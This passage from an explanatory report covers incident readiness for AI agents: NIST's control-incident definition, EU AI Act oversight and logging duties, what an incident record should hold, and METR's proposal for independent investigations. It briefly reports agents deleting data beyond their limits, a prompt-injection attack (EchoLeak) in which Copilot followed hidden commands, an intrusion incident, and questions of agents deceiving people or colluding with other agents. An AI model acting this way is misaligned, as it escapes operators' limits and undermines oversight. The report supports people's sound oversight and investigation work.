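NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with CISA and the National Security Agency, followed in October. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but its ten voluntary practices may also apply to companies that use such agents. The practices include setting severity levels in advance, running drills, notifying the government, and verifying and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. OpenAI failed to take that last step adequately in July.

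Under NIST's definition, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's limits or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The PocketOS deletion would count as a control incident, but a successful EchoLeak attack would not, because the definition treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. A company that counted only control incidents would miss many attacks, so it also needs its ordinary security-incident procedure.

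NIST's separate work on agent identity is less advanced. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to the February concept paper, and the NCCoE has published a summary of them. Booth and colleagues plan a practice guide with example set-ups built from commercial products. The project covers agents inside companies first and leaves agents from untrusted outside parties for later.

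### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act creates binding duties for companies that use AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 26 contains the main ones on oversight and logging:

- The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
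- It must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Many internal agents fall outside these duties because the classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, not its level of access. An agent that tidies up ordinary office servers is generally not high-risk, even if its administrator account lets it delete everything on them, whereas one that ranks job applicants generally is, even if it can only read their applications. The shop's agent is not covered as long as it corrects addresses, but it probably would be if it assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay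 in instalments. Data protection law can apply whether or not an agent is high-risk.

### What an incident record should contain

Suppose a customer asks the shop to use the new address on an attached invoice. The invoice shows two addresses, the agent enters the wrong one, and a parcel goes missing. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method for finding the cause, based partly on how investigators study aviation accidents. They look for three kinds of factor:

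- System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. For example, its software may have cut off the second page of the invoice.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the available information. The customer's request may have been ambiguous.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice information, understand it, choose an action or carry it out. The agent may have taken the billing address for the delivery address.

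Each explanation suggests a different repair, so the shop needs a record that can distinguish between them.

| What to record | In the shop's case |
|---|---|
| Instructions and inputs | The ticket, the invoice as the agent received it and the agent's fixed instructions |
| Reasoning and actions | Any available reasoning, each tool call and its result, with times |
| System details | The exact model version, its settings and recent changes to the agent program |
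| Tool details | The tool's version and permissions, and the customer's address before and after |
| Response | Who received the complaint or alert, when, what they decided and why |

The first four rows follow Ezell and colleagues. The row on the response is an addition, because the staff's decisions at OpenAI mattered as much as the agents' actions. Kotz, summarising comments that two industry coalitions sent to NIST, also asks for a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did. The shop can do this by storing the customer's original request with the record of the agent's actions.

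In the EchoLeak case, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need records of the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

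Complete records contain private information, so one proposal is to put a redacted version in the incident report and keep the full one for investigators. The same proposal includes a default storage period that a company can extend. In 2025, Anthropic's default was 30 days, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default. Thirty days would be too short for a problem like the one at OpenAI that took 68 days to recognise. A company that relies on its supplier's copy may find that the records from the start of an incident are already gone.

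### Independent investigations

A company that investigates its own agent has a stake in the findings. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called for AI companies to track such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks these investigations should examine how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, whether its training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix deals with the cause.

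Investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and permission to run the models involved. They would also need to search the training data for similar incidents. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. METR does this kind of work itself and might benefit from the proposal, but the OpenAI case supports the idea, because the outside researchers' assignment there did not cover why staff let the run continue in June.

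An ordinary company cannot provide most of this access, because its supplier holds the model and the training data. The shop could still give an outside investigator its full session record and let them interview the staff on the rota. The investigator would also have to rerun the same model version to find out how often the agent picks the wrong address from that invoice, but the supplier may have withdrawn that version by then.
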